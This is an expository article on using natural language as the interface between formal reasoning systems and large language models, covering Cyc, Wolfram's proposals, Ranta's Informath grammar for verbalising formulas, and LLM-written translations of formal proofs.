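# Natural language as an interface between formal reasoning systems and large language models

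## Formal reasoners, language models and the proposal to connect them in ordinary language

A formal reasoning system, or reasoner, is a program that holds statements in a formal language and derives or checks conclusions by explicit rules. Reasoners include theorem provers, solvers that decide whether a set of constraints can all hold together, and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, which check formal proofs step by step. A large language model, by contrast, is a program trained on an enormous body of text, and it works by continuing whatever text it receives.

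Since 2023 several researchers have proposed connecting formal reasoners and language models through ordinary language. Such a system would translate the reasoner's formulas into English for the model, then translate the model's English back into formulas. Turning a formal expression into natural language is usually called *verbalisation*, or informalisation in papers on mathematics. The reverse is called *formalisation*, or autoformalisation when a machine does it. Neither program needs to be rebuilt, and a person can read everything the two exchange. The drawback is that an English sentence can have two readings where a formula has one, and a fluent paraphrase can drop a condition without anyone noticing.

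### A rule and what follows from it

Take a rule from a company's handbook: "Every employee who handles cash has a supervisor." In first-order logic, the standard formal language for such statements, it becomes

∀x((Employee(x) ∧ HandlesCash(x)) → ∃y Supervises(y,x))

Employee, HandlesCash and Supervises are predicates, which name properties and relations. Employee(x) is true when x is an employee, and Supervises(y,x) is true when y supervises x. ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The quantifiers ∀x and ∃y mean "for every x" and "there is at least one y". The whole formula means that for every x, if x is an employee and x handles cash, then there is at least one y such that y supervises x.

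Now we add two facts, Employee(ana) and HandlesCash(ana). A reasoner substitutes Ana for x, finds that both conditions hold, and derives ∃y Supervises(y,ana), which means that somebody supervises Ana. The rule and the two facts *entail* this conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every situation where all three are true. We cannot derive the supervisor's name from these premises, or anything about Ben, an employee who never handles cash. The rule also holds in a company where nobody handles cash and, as written, in one where Ana supervises herself.

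Many reasoners reach the same result by contradiction. They add the opposite of the claim to the premises, here ¬∃y Supervises(y,ana), "Nobody supervises Ana" (¬ means "not"), and look for a contradiction. If they find one, the claim follows. If they find a situation in which every premise is true and the claim is false, they have a counterexample, and the claim does not follow. Sometimes they find neither, because no program can settle every such question in full first-order logic, and in practice reasoners can run out of time.

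Two formulas are *logically equivalent* if they are true in exactly the same situations. The cash rule is equivalent to ¬∃x(Employee(x) ∧ HandlesCash(x) ∧ ¬∃y Supervises(y,x)), "There is no employee who handles cash and lacks a supervisor." The two formulas look different but have the same consequences. Changing the order of the quantifiers, however, changes the meaning. The formula ∃y∀x((Employee(x) ∧ HandlesCash(x)) → Supervises(y,x)) requires a single person who supervises every employee who handles cash. This stronger formula entails the cash rule, but not the reverse. For example, if the only employees who handle cash are two cashiers, each with one supervisor and not the same one, the cash rule is true and the stronger formula is false.

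English often hides the difference. The AI researcher Doug Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother" in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not all share one mother. In logic, the first sentence begins with "there exists" and the second with "for each". People pick the right reading because they know about monarchies and families, but a formal reasoner must be given the order of the quantifiers explicitly.

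### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model receives its input, the prompt, as text. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers have since added to this process, for example with further training on problems with checkable answers, long written working before the reply, and tools that the model can call, but the basic operation still takes in text and produces text.

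Nothing in this process corresponds to a reasoner's store of formulas. A reasoner treats the name HandlesCash as an arbitrary label, so replacing it everywhere with P17 leaves every derivation valid. For a model, the words carry much of the information, because training has connected "cash" with tills, banknotes and theft, and "P17" with almost nothing. When a model receives the cash rule in a prompt, the rule influences thousands of numbers, and a reasoner has no obvious single place to read it from. Both programs can, however, handle text.

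The text need not be English, since models can also read logical notation and write program code. In the most common arrangement, the model translates a problem from English into formulas, and a solver then makes the deductions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to reduce fluent falsehoods, treats this as the core idea of combining models with symbolic reasoning and cites the systems Logic-LM and ChatLogic. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, describes the same two stages and recent versions in which the model writes Prolog, a logic-programming language, to apply statutes. In this arrangement, exactness depends entirely on the model's initial translation. When the reasoner's output is translated into a sentence instead, the original is an exact formula, and anyone who doubts the sentence can compare it with that formula.

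### Cyc and the five uses

The reasoner Lenat and Marcus had in mind was Cyc, a project Lenat launched in 1984 to write down common sense in logic by hand. Ordinary language was part of the plan from the start. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu, according to which Lenat predicted that Cyc would learn by reading natural-language texts once it had enough knowledge. Cyc never reached that stage, and its staff kept writing most of its knowledge by hand.

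Cyc's staff looked in ordinary texts for things the writer had left unsaid. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that the wet head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff recorded such knowledge in as general a form as they could defend, for instance that animals have heads. Almost all such statements are default rules, which hold unless a stated exception applies. By 2023 Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written assertions in CycL, a formal language that can express statements about other statements, such as what one government wants another to fear. This expressiveness made deduction slow, and over 1,100 specialised reasoners did the deduction. Lenat's team had switched off the general theorem prover about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out on it.

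Lenat and Marcus show the style of reasoning with a small case. A person sees their daughter take her first step; is that person smiling? The situation goes into a formula with variables for the person, the daughter and the event, plus a clause that rules out any earlier walking. Six rules bridge the gap:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
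- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The reasoner assumes that the person is not smiling. From the rules that daughters are children and that people love their children, it infers that people love their daughters, and therefore that this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. The chain of steps also serves as the answer to "Why?" Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof, because the rules hold only by default.

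Cyc is suited to an exchange with a language model because it has templates that turn anything in CycL into English that Lenat and Marcus call "passable". Further rules join the steps of an argument into a stilted but readable paragraph. Lenat and Marcus regard producing English as the easy part. They place understanding open-ended English among the hardest problems in AI, and they hoped language models would help with it. They set out five uses for combining Cyc with a language model.

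Cyc could help reject a model's false statements. Lenat and Marcus imagine the two systems as devil's advocates, where each would have to argue for the negation of the other's output. If a model wrote that nobody supervises Ana, a reasoner with the handbook rule could argue against it. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard already offered to run a web search on its own answers and still made things up. Lenat and Marcus take this as a warning that such checking is hard to integrate.

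Cyc could also reason forward from its rules to generate millions or billions of default-true statements for future models to train on. These could supply common sense missing from existing text, much of which is never written down because everyone takes it for granted. For example, hardly anyone has had reason to write that people believe cats can breathe. If Cyc could process English better, it could also remove or correct falsehoods in training data before training begins.

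Language models could suggest new rules to Cyc by translating English sentences into CycL. Cyc would clean up each translation and check whether it could already prove or disprove the result. GPT-3's one published attempt at CycL contained serious errors, so Lenat and Marcus also propose a training scheme. Cyc verbalises a formula it already holds, the model translates the English back into CycL, and the original formula serves as the correct answer. Human editors would meanwhile improve the templates for verbalising, and the model might eventually take over that task too.

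In the use that Lenat and Marcus call inference, Cyc would take the last several statements in a conversation, derive consequences, and pass them to the model. For example, if someone mentions that Ana, an employee, has moved to the till, Cyc would add that somebody supervises Ana, and the model could use that in its reply. Lenat and Marcus expected this to be easy once translation worked in both directions.

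The remaining use is explanation. Cyc records every rule and fact behind each argument, with its source, and could supply that record where a model's answer has none. For this use, Lenat and Marcus can cite a finished project, which Cyc's company Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic carried out for the US National Library of Medicine. Statistics had linked mutations to diseases, but the links were very noisy. Cyc searched for a causal chain behind each one. In one example, a mutation sits next to a gene, the gene makes a protein, and so on for ten steps to early osteoporosis. The intermediate steps gave predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, that could be tested against patient records. The project demonstrates well what a reasoner can do with a statistical guess, but the guesses came from patient databases and not from a language model, so it did not test English as the link between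 a reasoner and a language model.

The same is true of everything else in the paper, apart from the single sentence given to GPT-3. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call the pairing of Cyc and a language model purely an idea for the future, and they point out that outsiders can hardly assess Cyc because it is proprietary. Lenat died soon after the paper appeared. Marcus wrote in an obituary that Cyc was neither a success nor a failure, and did not expect anyone to use it as a drop-in replacement for language models. Liu, in *Cyc*, is harsher and sees no evidence of general intelligence after 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. These objections to Cyc's ambitions weaken the idea of the exchange much less, because it could use any reasoner that can produce sentences.

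### Wolfram's version

Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the question-answering engine Wolfram|Alpha, had made a related case half a year before. In *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, Wolfram (2023) starts from the observation that ChatGPT and Wolfram|Alpha already share an interface, natural language. In one simple test, ChatGPT gave a wrong distance from Chicago to Tokyo. Wolfram added Wolfram|Alpha's answer to the prompt, and ChatGPT accepted the correction and gave the right figure the next time. When ChatGPT invented livestock numbers for Turkey, Wolfram had it list the facts that needed checking, ran them through Wolfram|Alpha and had ChatGPT rewrite its answer with the results.

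Cyc turns formulas into English tolerably well but struggles with English input, which is Wolfram|Alpha's strength. Wolfram|Alpha converts English questions into Wolfram Language, a formal language that a computer can execute, so in Wolfram's scheme ChatGPT never has to be precise. The two systems also differ in content. Wolfram|Alpha handles things such as distances, integrals and animal populations, while Cyc contains everyday rules about things such as people and horses. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) endorses Lenat's early view that an AI must have a lot of knowledge of the world built in.

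Wolfram's evidence was a handful of exchanges he chose himself, about a product he sells. His proposal did lead to a working plugin, which he announced two and a half months later in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023). OpenAI has since discontinued plugins, and in February 2026 Wolfram relaunched the idea in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* as "computation-augmented generation", which feeds computed results into a model's text as the model produces it. According to Wolfram's *Foundation Tool* page, the tool itself writes and runs the Wolfram Language code for each request, so the symbolic system still does the formal work, as in the first proposal.

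### Putting the symbolic system in charge

In Wolfram's scheme, the chatbot handles the conversation and calls on a formal system for expertise. *Large Language Models Need Symbolic AI* (Hammond and Leake, 2023) proposes the reverse, with symbolic AI as "the driver" and the language model as a component for fluent wording. The symbolic system determines what information the user wants, collects the facts from databases or by inference, and writes the prompt. The language model turns the facts into prose, which the symbolic system checks against those facts and filters before the user sees it. The position paper reports no results, but one such system was under development.

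Tudor and colleagues describe systems that already work this way, built around s(CASP), an open-source reasoner for rules with exceptions. One is a restaurant-recommendation chatbot whose rules include the information it needs before making a recommendation, such as the customer's budget, food preferences and whether children are coming. A language model translates the customer's remarks into predicates. The reasoner tracks what information is missing and directs the conversation to obtain it. If a remark contradicts earlier ones, the reasoner either discards it or sends it back for clarification. Once the information is complete, the rules determine the restaurant and provide the reasons in English. Tudor and colleagues also give s(CASP) the top score on nearly all of Lenat and Marcus's sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI. The chatbot is better evidence than these scores, because they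 graded their own system without a common test.

*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to supply new knowledge to a symbolic language analyser. The analyser has an ontology (a structured catalogue of about 9,000 concepts) and a lexicon of about 30,000 word senses. It can often narrow down the meaning of an unknown word. In "Insert the fuse into the holder", for example, "holder" must mean something into which things can be inserted. A language model then proposes an entry, which must fit the ontology's constraints. In a trial with Claude 4.5 on one short text about changing a fuse on a ship, the procedure yielded nine lexicon entries and two new concepts, all of which passed validation. The trial did not measure accuracy at scale. The model also carried out every step of the acquisition itself, including those that the design could assign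 to symbolic modules, so passing validation is weaker evidence than passing an independent check would be.

### What has aged, and what a reasoner still offers

All these proposals assume that language models are fluent but poor at reasoning. Hammond and Leake held that a statistical model can capture likely alternatives but cannot identify a conclusion as definitive. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT first wrote that Romeo commits suicide and then could not determine whether he dies in the play. Wolfram found that ChatGPT failed to compute 3 to the power of 73.

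This description is badly out of date for the models of late 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a count of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis after months of guided work with the company's model Claude. Such systems can plainly produce long chains of valid inference. These results don't settle how reliably a model handles a given page of rules on a given day, but an argument for formal reasoners can no longer start from the premise that models cannot reason.

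The Riemann proof also shows why formal reasoners are useful. It was released as 17 million lines of Lean code with no human-readable paper, and mathematicians accepted it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks that justified their confidence: experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Demand for such verification is growing. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mentions that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because it lacked a Lean verification, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits Lean with letting researchers trust AI-generated work.

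A guarantee of this sort depends first on the checker being correct. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small central component, has approved every step. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike of bugs in the kernel and other checkers during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Developers responded with more independent checkers and with some that have themselves been formally proved correct. The guarantee also depends on the formal statement having the intended meaning, which is harder to ensure. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For a theorem that is not already in Lean's library, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim. The proof checker cannot do this because the claim is in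 natural language.

A reasoner also leaves an audit trail. For "Somebody supervises Ana", the trail contains the rule, the two facts and, if the company keeps such records, the handbook page and the date of the staff list. A model can also write a justification, often a correct one, but Tudor and colleagues object that it may use different reasoning from that which produced the answer. However, an audit trail does not always explain the result. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres observes that the checks establish the result without explaining it.

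Another argument is that a formal system can supply knowledge that a model lacks. Cyc's stock of common sense was meant to do this, but has probably lost much of its value as models have improved. A staff list is still useful, because no public text records whether Ana is on the till this week, and a model cannot work it out without access to the company's records. The same is true of live data, which Wolfram was already feeding to ChatGPT in 2023. This seems the most durable of the original arguments, since better reasoning does not weaken it.

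### Four kinds of message

The proposals differ in who directs whom, but the traffic between reasoner and model comes down to four kinds of message.

| Message | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | Reasoner to model | "Every employee who handles cash has a supervisor. Ana is an employee. Ana handles cash." |
| Verdict | Reasoner to model | "It does not follow that Ben supervises Ana. Dana might be the only supervisor." |
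| Question | Reasoner to model | "Does Carla handle cash?" |
| Reply | Model to reasoner | "Carla covers the till on Saturdays." |

Facts and rules give the model material to work from. They include the consequences that Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to add to a conversation and the sentences they wanted it to write for training. The translation must be *faithful*, meaning that it keeps the full meaning of its source and adds nothing.

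A verdict is the result of checking something the model has proposed. The proposal may follow from the premises, contradict them, or do neither. The reasoner can often include the grounds for its verdict, such as a counterexample (like Dana in the table) or an *unsatisfiable core* (a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own).

Questions arise when a derivation stops because a fact is missing. The restaurant chatbot relies on these questions, but the customer answers them and the language model only translates.

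Facts, verdicts and questions each come from a formula or formal result, so a doubtful sentence can be checked against its source. Replies are harder to check because they begin as English. For example, whether covering the till on Saturdays makes HandlesCash(carla) true depends on what the handbook's author meant by handling cash, and neither the reply nor the formula contains that information.

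## How a formula is turned into a sentence

Facts, rules, questions and verdicts all start as formulas in the reasoner and have to be translated into English. Developers use fixed templates, grammars or language models to do this. The choice affects how natural the English sounds and how sure we can be that it preserves the formula's meaning.

### Fixed templates

A template is a sentence with gaps. The programmer writes one for each predicate, such as "X is an employee", "X handles cash" and "X supervises Y". Each logical symbol gets one too: "A and B" for ∧, "if A, then B" for the arrow, "for every x, A" for ∀x and "there is a y such that A" for ∃y. The program starts at the outermost symbol of the formula, fills its gaps with the parts underneath, and repeats this until only names and variables remain. The cash rule becomes:

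"For every x, if x is an employee and x handles cash, then there is a y such that y supervises x."

This is accurate but clumsy, and it quickly gets worse as formulas grow because English has no brackets to show where each "if" or "and" ends.

A longer template can cover a whole pattern at once. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), a study of whether language models can tell if a set of sentences is consistent, pairs "Every o who is a p is a q" with ∀x((o(x) ∧ p(x)) → q(x)). The cash rule almost fits this template. If we replace ∃y Supervises(y,x) with a single predicate, say Supervised(x), we get "Every employee who is a cash handler is a supervised person." That reads a little better, but it changes the formula. A reasoner cannot derive from Supervised(ana) that somebody supervises Ana unless we add a rule connecting the two predicates.

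Templates are popular in experiments because they let the experimenter change the wording while keeping the logic fixed. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) uses six sets of templates for clauses that join two simple statements with "or". In the plainest set, a clause becomes "Either A is true or B is false (or both)". "Or both" is needed because logical "or" allows both statements to be true, while English "or" often doesn't. Other sets turn the same clause into a rule about rooms that are lit or dark, doors that are open or closed, or guests who do or don't attend a party.

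Some working systems also use templates to write input for a language model. *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2025) describes a symbolic system that has several candidate meanings for a sentence, written in CycL, and needs a language model to help choose between them. A built-in function splits each candidate into separate statements, verbalises each statement with templates much like Cyc's own, and joins the results with semicolons. Our two facts would become "Ana is an employee; Ana handles cash". The English is sometimes imperfect, but for this purpose it only has to show how the candidates differ.

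### From templates to grammars

A simple template can produce ungrammatical sentences because it doesn't handle inflection. If we put "a and c" into "X is odd", we get "a and c is odd". In French the adjective also changes with the gender of the noun, and in German case matters as well. A programmer can write a template for each combination, but every added feature multiplies the number of templates. With a grammar, the programmer writes each rule once and it applies to every sentence.

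Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to turn formulas into sentences for decades. Ranta's *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) begins the history with Automath, an early proof checker that its creator, N. G. de Bruijn, paired with a "mathematical vernacular", and with Mizar, a proof system whose software can produce journal articles. In the 1990s, Yann Coscoy, Gilles Kahn and Laurent Théry extracted text from proofs in Coq, the proof assistant now named Rocq. The output of such systems tends to become hard to read as statements and proofs get more complex.

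Other projects worked in the opposite direction, from English to logic, using *controlled natural languages*. These are parts of a natural language restricted by a grammar so that a program can translate them into logic. Examples for mathematics include Naproche, ForTheL and MathNat. Many controlled natural languages began as teaching tools, though Naproche has since been used in advanced mathematics too. Their weakness is that a sentence outside the grammar gets no translation. For example, the slides *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2025) describe a grammar that accepts "5 is not even" but rejects "5 can't be even".

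The computer scientist Aarne Ranta has worked on grammars for formal mathematics since the 1990s. His current system, Informath, dates from 2024. That year, Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and Mateja Jamnik raised three objections to using rules to turn formulas into sentences: the resulting sentences are rigid, the tools are hard to build, and each formal language needs its own tool. Ranta presents Informath as an answer to these objections.

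### Abstract and concrete syntax

Informath produces its sentences with Grammatical Framework (GF), a programming language for writing grammars that first appeared in 1998. A GF grammar has two layers. The *abstract syntax* lists the kinds of phrase and the ways to combine them, without any words. The *concrete syntax* gives the words and their order for one language.

For example, Informath's abstract syntax contains a function

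AdjProp : Adj → Exp → Prop

which takes an adjective (Adj) and an expression (Exp) and makes a proposition (Prop). Applied to the adjective even_Adj and the expression x, it gives a small tree with AdjProp at the top and the two parts below it. A simple English concrete syntax would add the rule "write the expression, then *is*, then the adjective", which turns the tree into "x is even".

The English rules mark every expression as singular or plural, and AdjProp selects "is" or "are" to match, as in "x and y are even". The French rules also mark gender. These markings don't affect the abstract syntax, so one tree can yield a sentence in every language that has a concrete syntax.

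GF's name for turning a tree into a sentence is *linearisation*. It is *compositional*, which means that the result for a whole tree depends only on the function at the top and on the results for the subtrees. With an asterisk for linearisation, Ranta writes this as

(f t₁ … tₙ)* = f* t₁* … tₙ*

To produce "x is even", GF linearises even_Adj and x, then combines the results using the English rule for AdjProp. This compositionality allows GF to run the same rules backwards and parse a sentence into a tree, but it also limits what linearisation can do. For instance, the rule for "for all" cannot inspect its subtree, so it cannot check whether the variable occurs only once and leave it out. Informath has to make such changes to the tree before linearisation.

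Most of the grammatical detail comes from GF's Resource Grammar Library, which covers the basic structures of around 40 languages. Informath's own grammar has only about 200 rules. Expressing them as ordinary context-free rules, with a separate rule for every combination of features such as number and gender, would take 87,000 rules.

### A theorem on its way through Informath

Ranta's standard example is a small theorem named prop110: if a and c are odd integers, then ab + bc is even for every integer b. (It is true because ab + bc equals b(a + c), and the sum of two odd numbers is even.)

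A user might have written prop110 in Lean, Rocq or the proof assistant Agda. Existing converters translate all three into Dedukti, a very small formal language designed as a hub between proof systems. Assaf, Burel and colleagues (2023) show in *Dedukti* that the language can express many logics, and they used it to check large proof libraries from five other systems. Thanks to Dedukti, Informath needs only one verbaliser for all its source languages.

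Dedukti treats a proposition as the type of its own proofs. Given an integer a, an integer c and a proof that both are odd, prop110 therefore yields a proof that the sum is even for every integer b. Operations stand before the things they apply to, so the conclusion reads:

```
Proof (forall Int (b => even (plus (times a b) (times b c))))
```

The next stage is MathCore, a minimal controlled natural language that matches Dedukti almost one to one. According to Ranta's technical guide to the software (2025), MathCore has around 70 functions for combining phrases. Informath first separates the hypotheses from the conclusion. A hypothesis that introduces an object becomes "Let a be an integer", and one that introduces a proposition becomes "Assume that a is odd and c is odd". The conclusion follows the same pattern as our templates, opening with "for all integers b" and spelling out ab + bc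 in words as a sum of two products. MathCore puts brackets around a complex proposition that sits inside another.

Informath then passes the MathCore tree to a richer grammar, MathExtensions, meant to approximate how mathematicians write. Ten rewriting passes look for better ways to express the same content. One technique, *aggregation*, merges statements that share a part, so that "a is odd and c is odd" becomes "a and c are odd". The passes can also replace words with formulas ("ab + bc" for the sum of the two products) or move a quantifier to the end of the sentence. GF then linearises the resulting trees. In the English example in Ranta's paper, one sentence introduces a and c as integers, the next adds the assumption that they are odd, and the conclusion is "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b." GF also produces French, German and Swedish versions from the same tree structure.

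### Where the words come from

Dedukti's constants are only labels, so Informath looks up the words for them in a *symbol table*. Users can extend it by writing example phrases, without any knowledge of GF. An entry for divisibility looks like this:

Div : "#1 divides #2" | "#2 is divisible by #1"

The numbers stand for the constant's arguments, and the bar separates alternative wordings. An entry can leave out an argument that mathematicians would never mention. In Dedukti, for instance, equality has three arguments, but its entry uses only #2 and #3 because the first is the type of the two things compared. The first wording must use words rather than symbols, because some concepts have no symbol and a symbolic expression can usually contain only other symbolic expressions.

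If a constant has no entry in the symbol table, Informath uses phrases such as "P holds for x". Ranta (2025) warns in the software's README that the output "will be quite bad" without a symbol table.

A wrong entry does more damage than a missing one. Informath checks that the number and types of the arguments match, but this check would not catch two arguments of the same type in the wrong order. If we entered Supervises as "#2 supervises #1", every sentence about supervision would be fluent but would reverse the roles, so Ana would appear to supervise her boss. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, one sample entry in Ranta's 2026 paper reads "X is congruent to Y modulo X", where the last letter should be Z.

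### What the rewriting may not change

The rewriting passes make the English more natural, and they could also distort it. To prevent this, Ranta requires them to satisfy a condition for every MathCore tree t:

NLG(t) ⊆ {t′ : semantics(t′) = t}

NLG stands for natural language generation, and NLG(t) is the set of all trees that the passes produce from t. The function semantics translates any tree of the richer grammar back into MathCore. The condition requires every variant to translate back into exactly the tree it came from. "a and c are odd" passes, because semantics expands it to "a is odd and c is odd". "a is odd" would fail, because the claim about c cannot be recovered from it. As long as the condition holds, the passes cannot drop a hypothesis or add a claim.

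The sign is ⊆ and not = because Informath is designed to leave out some sentences that have the right meaning. These sentences would mislead readers, for example when a negation and a quantifier could apply in either order.

The guarantee depends on the symbol table and on the code for semantics, which a programmer has to extend whenever the grammar grows. It also covers only the tree, which the reader doesn't see. Since two different trees can linearise to the same words, a reader or a language model can still recover the wrong one from the sentence.

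### Choosing among the variants

For prop110, the version of Informath in Ranta's 2025 slides generated 87 variants. It ranks them by a penalty, a weighted sum of seven counts: the size of the tree, its depth, the number of characters, the number of tokens (words and symbols), formulas with no word between them, sentences that open with a formula, and additional ways to parse the sentence. The weights are 1 by default, and the user can change them. The slides show the best variant, the worst and one from in between. The table leaves out the count of sentences that open with a formula because these three variants have none.

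| Variant | Tree size + depth | Characters | Tokens | Adjacent formulas | Extra parses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a, c ∈ Z, then puts the rest into one conditional, which ends "is even for every integer b" | 65 | 104 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 210 |
| Gives the integers, the assumption and the conclusion a sentence each; the last begins "Then for all integers b" | 66 | 118 | 43 | 1 | 0 | 228 |
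| Has the same three sentences in longer form, with "instances of integers", "we can prove that" (twice) and ab + bc spelled out in words | 85 | 230 | 72 | 0 | 2 | 389 |

With equal weights, length decides almost everything. The winner's second parse adds only one point to its penalty, and it scores 14 points lower on characters than the runner-up in the table, which has no second parse. If we raised the weight of extra parses to 20, the winner's penalty would be 229 and the unambiguous version would overtake it. The ambiguity is probably harmless in this case. The phrase "for every integer b" could belong to the whole conditional or only to its second half, but both readings are logically equivalent because b doesn't occur in the first half. However, the penalty only counts parses, so it would treat a dangerous ambiguity the same way. A high weight on extra parses seems safer for messages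 to a language model, where nobody may be watching for a misreading.

The variants also make good training data, because each is paired with a formula known to match it. Ranta and two colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on such pairs (about a thousand, according to the slides), which clearly improved its translation of English into Agda. Lenat and Marcus proposed a similar training scheme for Cyc. Ranta now thinks such training matters less, because coding agents have become good at formalisation.

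### The cash rule in Informath

Informath's vocabulary is mathematical, but its rules carry over to the handbook if we supply the words. Its quantifiers always range over a named kind of thing, so we have to choose one, and "person" is the natural choice. (The original formula was looser, and would have accepted a committee or a camera as the supervisor.) If we state the conditions as hypotheses, MathCore gives:

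"Let x be a person. Assume that x is an employee and x handles cash. Then there exists a person y such that y supervises x."

One of the rewriting rules lets Informath drop a variable that occurs exactly once in the scope of its quantifier and put the quantifier in its place, as in "every natural number is even or odd". In our handbook rule, y occurs once, so the last sentence becomes "Then some person supervises x." Since x occurs three times, it has to stay. To produce the handbook's wording, "Every employee who handles cash has a supervisor", Informath would need further rules for relative clauses and for turning the verb "supervises" into a noun. Even so, the three short sentences are easier to follow than the output of our templates, and each has an obvious counterpart in the formula.

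### Where Informath is unfinished

The biggest gap is proofs. Informath can render any Dedukti proof, but it does so step by step, and most of those steps are too obvious for a human author to include. Ranta cites an estimate that formalising a proof makes it 10 to 20 times longer, so a good verbaliser would have to leave out at least 90% of the formal text. Choosing what to omit and how to order the rest is a separate problem from grammar. In January 2026, Informath added a grammar for one common style of proof, described on its *old news* page as "very rudimentary".

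Another problem is that Informath often produces thousands of variants for a single statement, and every new grammar rule adds more. The program has to generate and score them all before it can sort them. Parsing sentences back into formulas produces a similarly large number of candidates.

Code converted from other proof assistants can also become much longer. In a case study on a textbook of homotopy type theory, a branch of advanced mathematics, the converter from Agda to Dedukti had to write out many details that Agda leaves implicit. The result was so complex that the person doing the study translated the Agda code by hand instead. Ranta accepts that Informath is not yet as fluent on converted code as on code written directly in Dedukti. This weakens his answer to the third objection, since most of the material is in proof assistants. People would like to read long AI-written Lean proofs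 in English, and Informath is far from being able to provide that.

Ranta supports his claims about fluency with sample output, mainly from undergraduate mathematics and a well-known list of 100 theorems. He doesn't test this output on readers, but the samples do read like textbook statements.

### Asking a language model

A language model can turn a formula into a sentence without a symbol table. Given the formula for the cash rule, a current model would very likely write "Every employee who handles cash has a supervisor" directly, because it has seen many sentences of that form. But it could also write "Every employee who handles cash has exactly one supervisor", which is a stronger claim, or shorten the rule to "Every employee has a supervisor". There is no condition like Ranta's to exclude these sentences.

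Some systems combine rules with a language model. *FOL2NS* (2026) uses a grammar to generate formulas of any chosen length and depth, inserts real words for the predicates, and then uses T5, an older and fairly small model, to turn the results into sentences. The rules ensure that the formulas are well-formed, but not that T5 translates them correctly.

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) provides a much larger example. It describes a system that translates research mathematics from English into Lean. Training and testing the system required theorems in both English and a formal language, but more than 58,000 of those the team had existed only in Lean or Mizar, so they used a model to write out all of these in English, including the proofs.

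The writer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. Its instructions are to skip the technical header of each file, plan the proof, and then write the theorem and proof as a textbook author would. It must state any definition the theorem depends on, keep the order of the proof, and describe each lemma in words without giving its formal name. The instructions include the line "Faithfulness to the formal proof is more important than elegance." A second model, CriticLeanGPT, then compares the draft with the formal source. If it rejects the draft, Claude Code revises it and tries again, and files that never pass go to a person.

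This procedure handles what Informath cannot. For the test set, Jana and colleagues picked Mizar theorems with especially long proofs, typically several hundred lines each. The median English proof is 708 words long, so the model evidently selected what to leave out.

The check at the end is weaker than it sounds, though, because CriticLeanGPT was trained to judge whether a Lean formalisation captures an English statement. About two thirds of the theorems here were in Mizar, a different formal language, and each came with a proof. Elsewhere in the same paper, Jana and colleagues decline to score whether their system's proofs are faithful because, they say, no reliable check exists and models judge proofs much less reliably than theorems. The same doubt applies to the English proofs in their own dataset. Their description of the procedure also omits how many drafts the judge rejected and what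 share of the accepted ones were wrong.

### Which direction is easier

Jana and colleagues justify the method by comparing the two directions of translation. A formal statement includes every hypothesis, type and quantifier, and a formal proof names each fact it uses, so the writer only has to put these into words. An English theorem often leaves things out, such as the assumption that a set is not empty. Whoever formalises it has to guess the missing parts and may get no sign that a guess was wrong. They argue that mistakes in verbalisation are mostly omissions or small shifts in meaning, which a judge can find by comparing the two texts.

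Ranta had answered the same view in June. His work on Informath turned up difficulties he had not expected, and he considers verbalisation harder than formalisation in one respect, because a program can check only the result of formalisation. Lean rejects a malformed formula or a faulty proof written by a model, but no program can reject a wrong English sentence in the same way, because English has no formal definition. Ranta's slides quote the linguist Kimmo Koskenniemi's maxim "Don't guess if you know", and he concludes that verbalisation needs tools that are reliable by construction, even if they take manual work.

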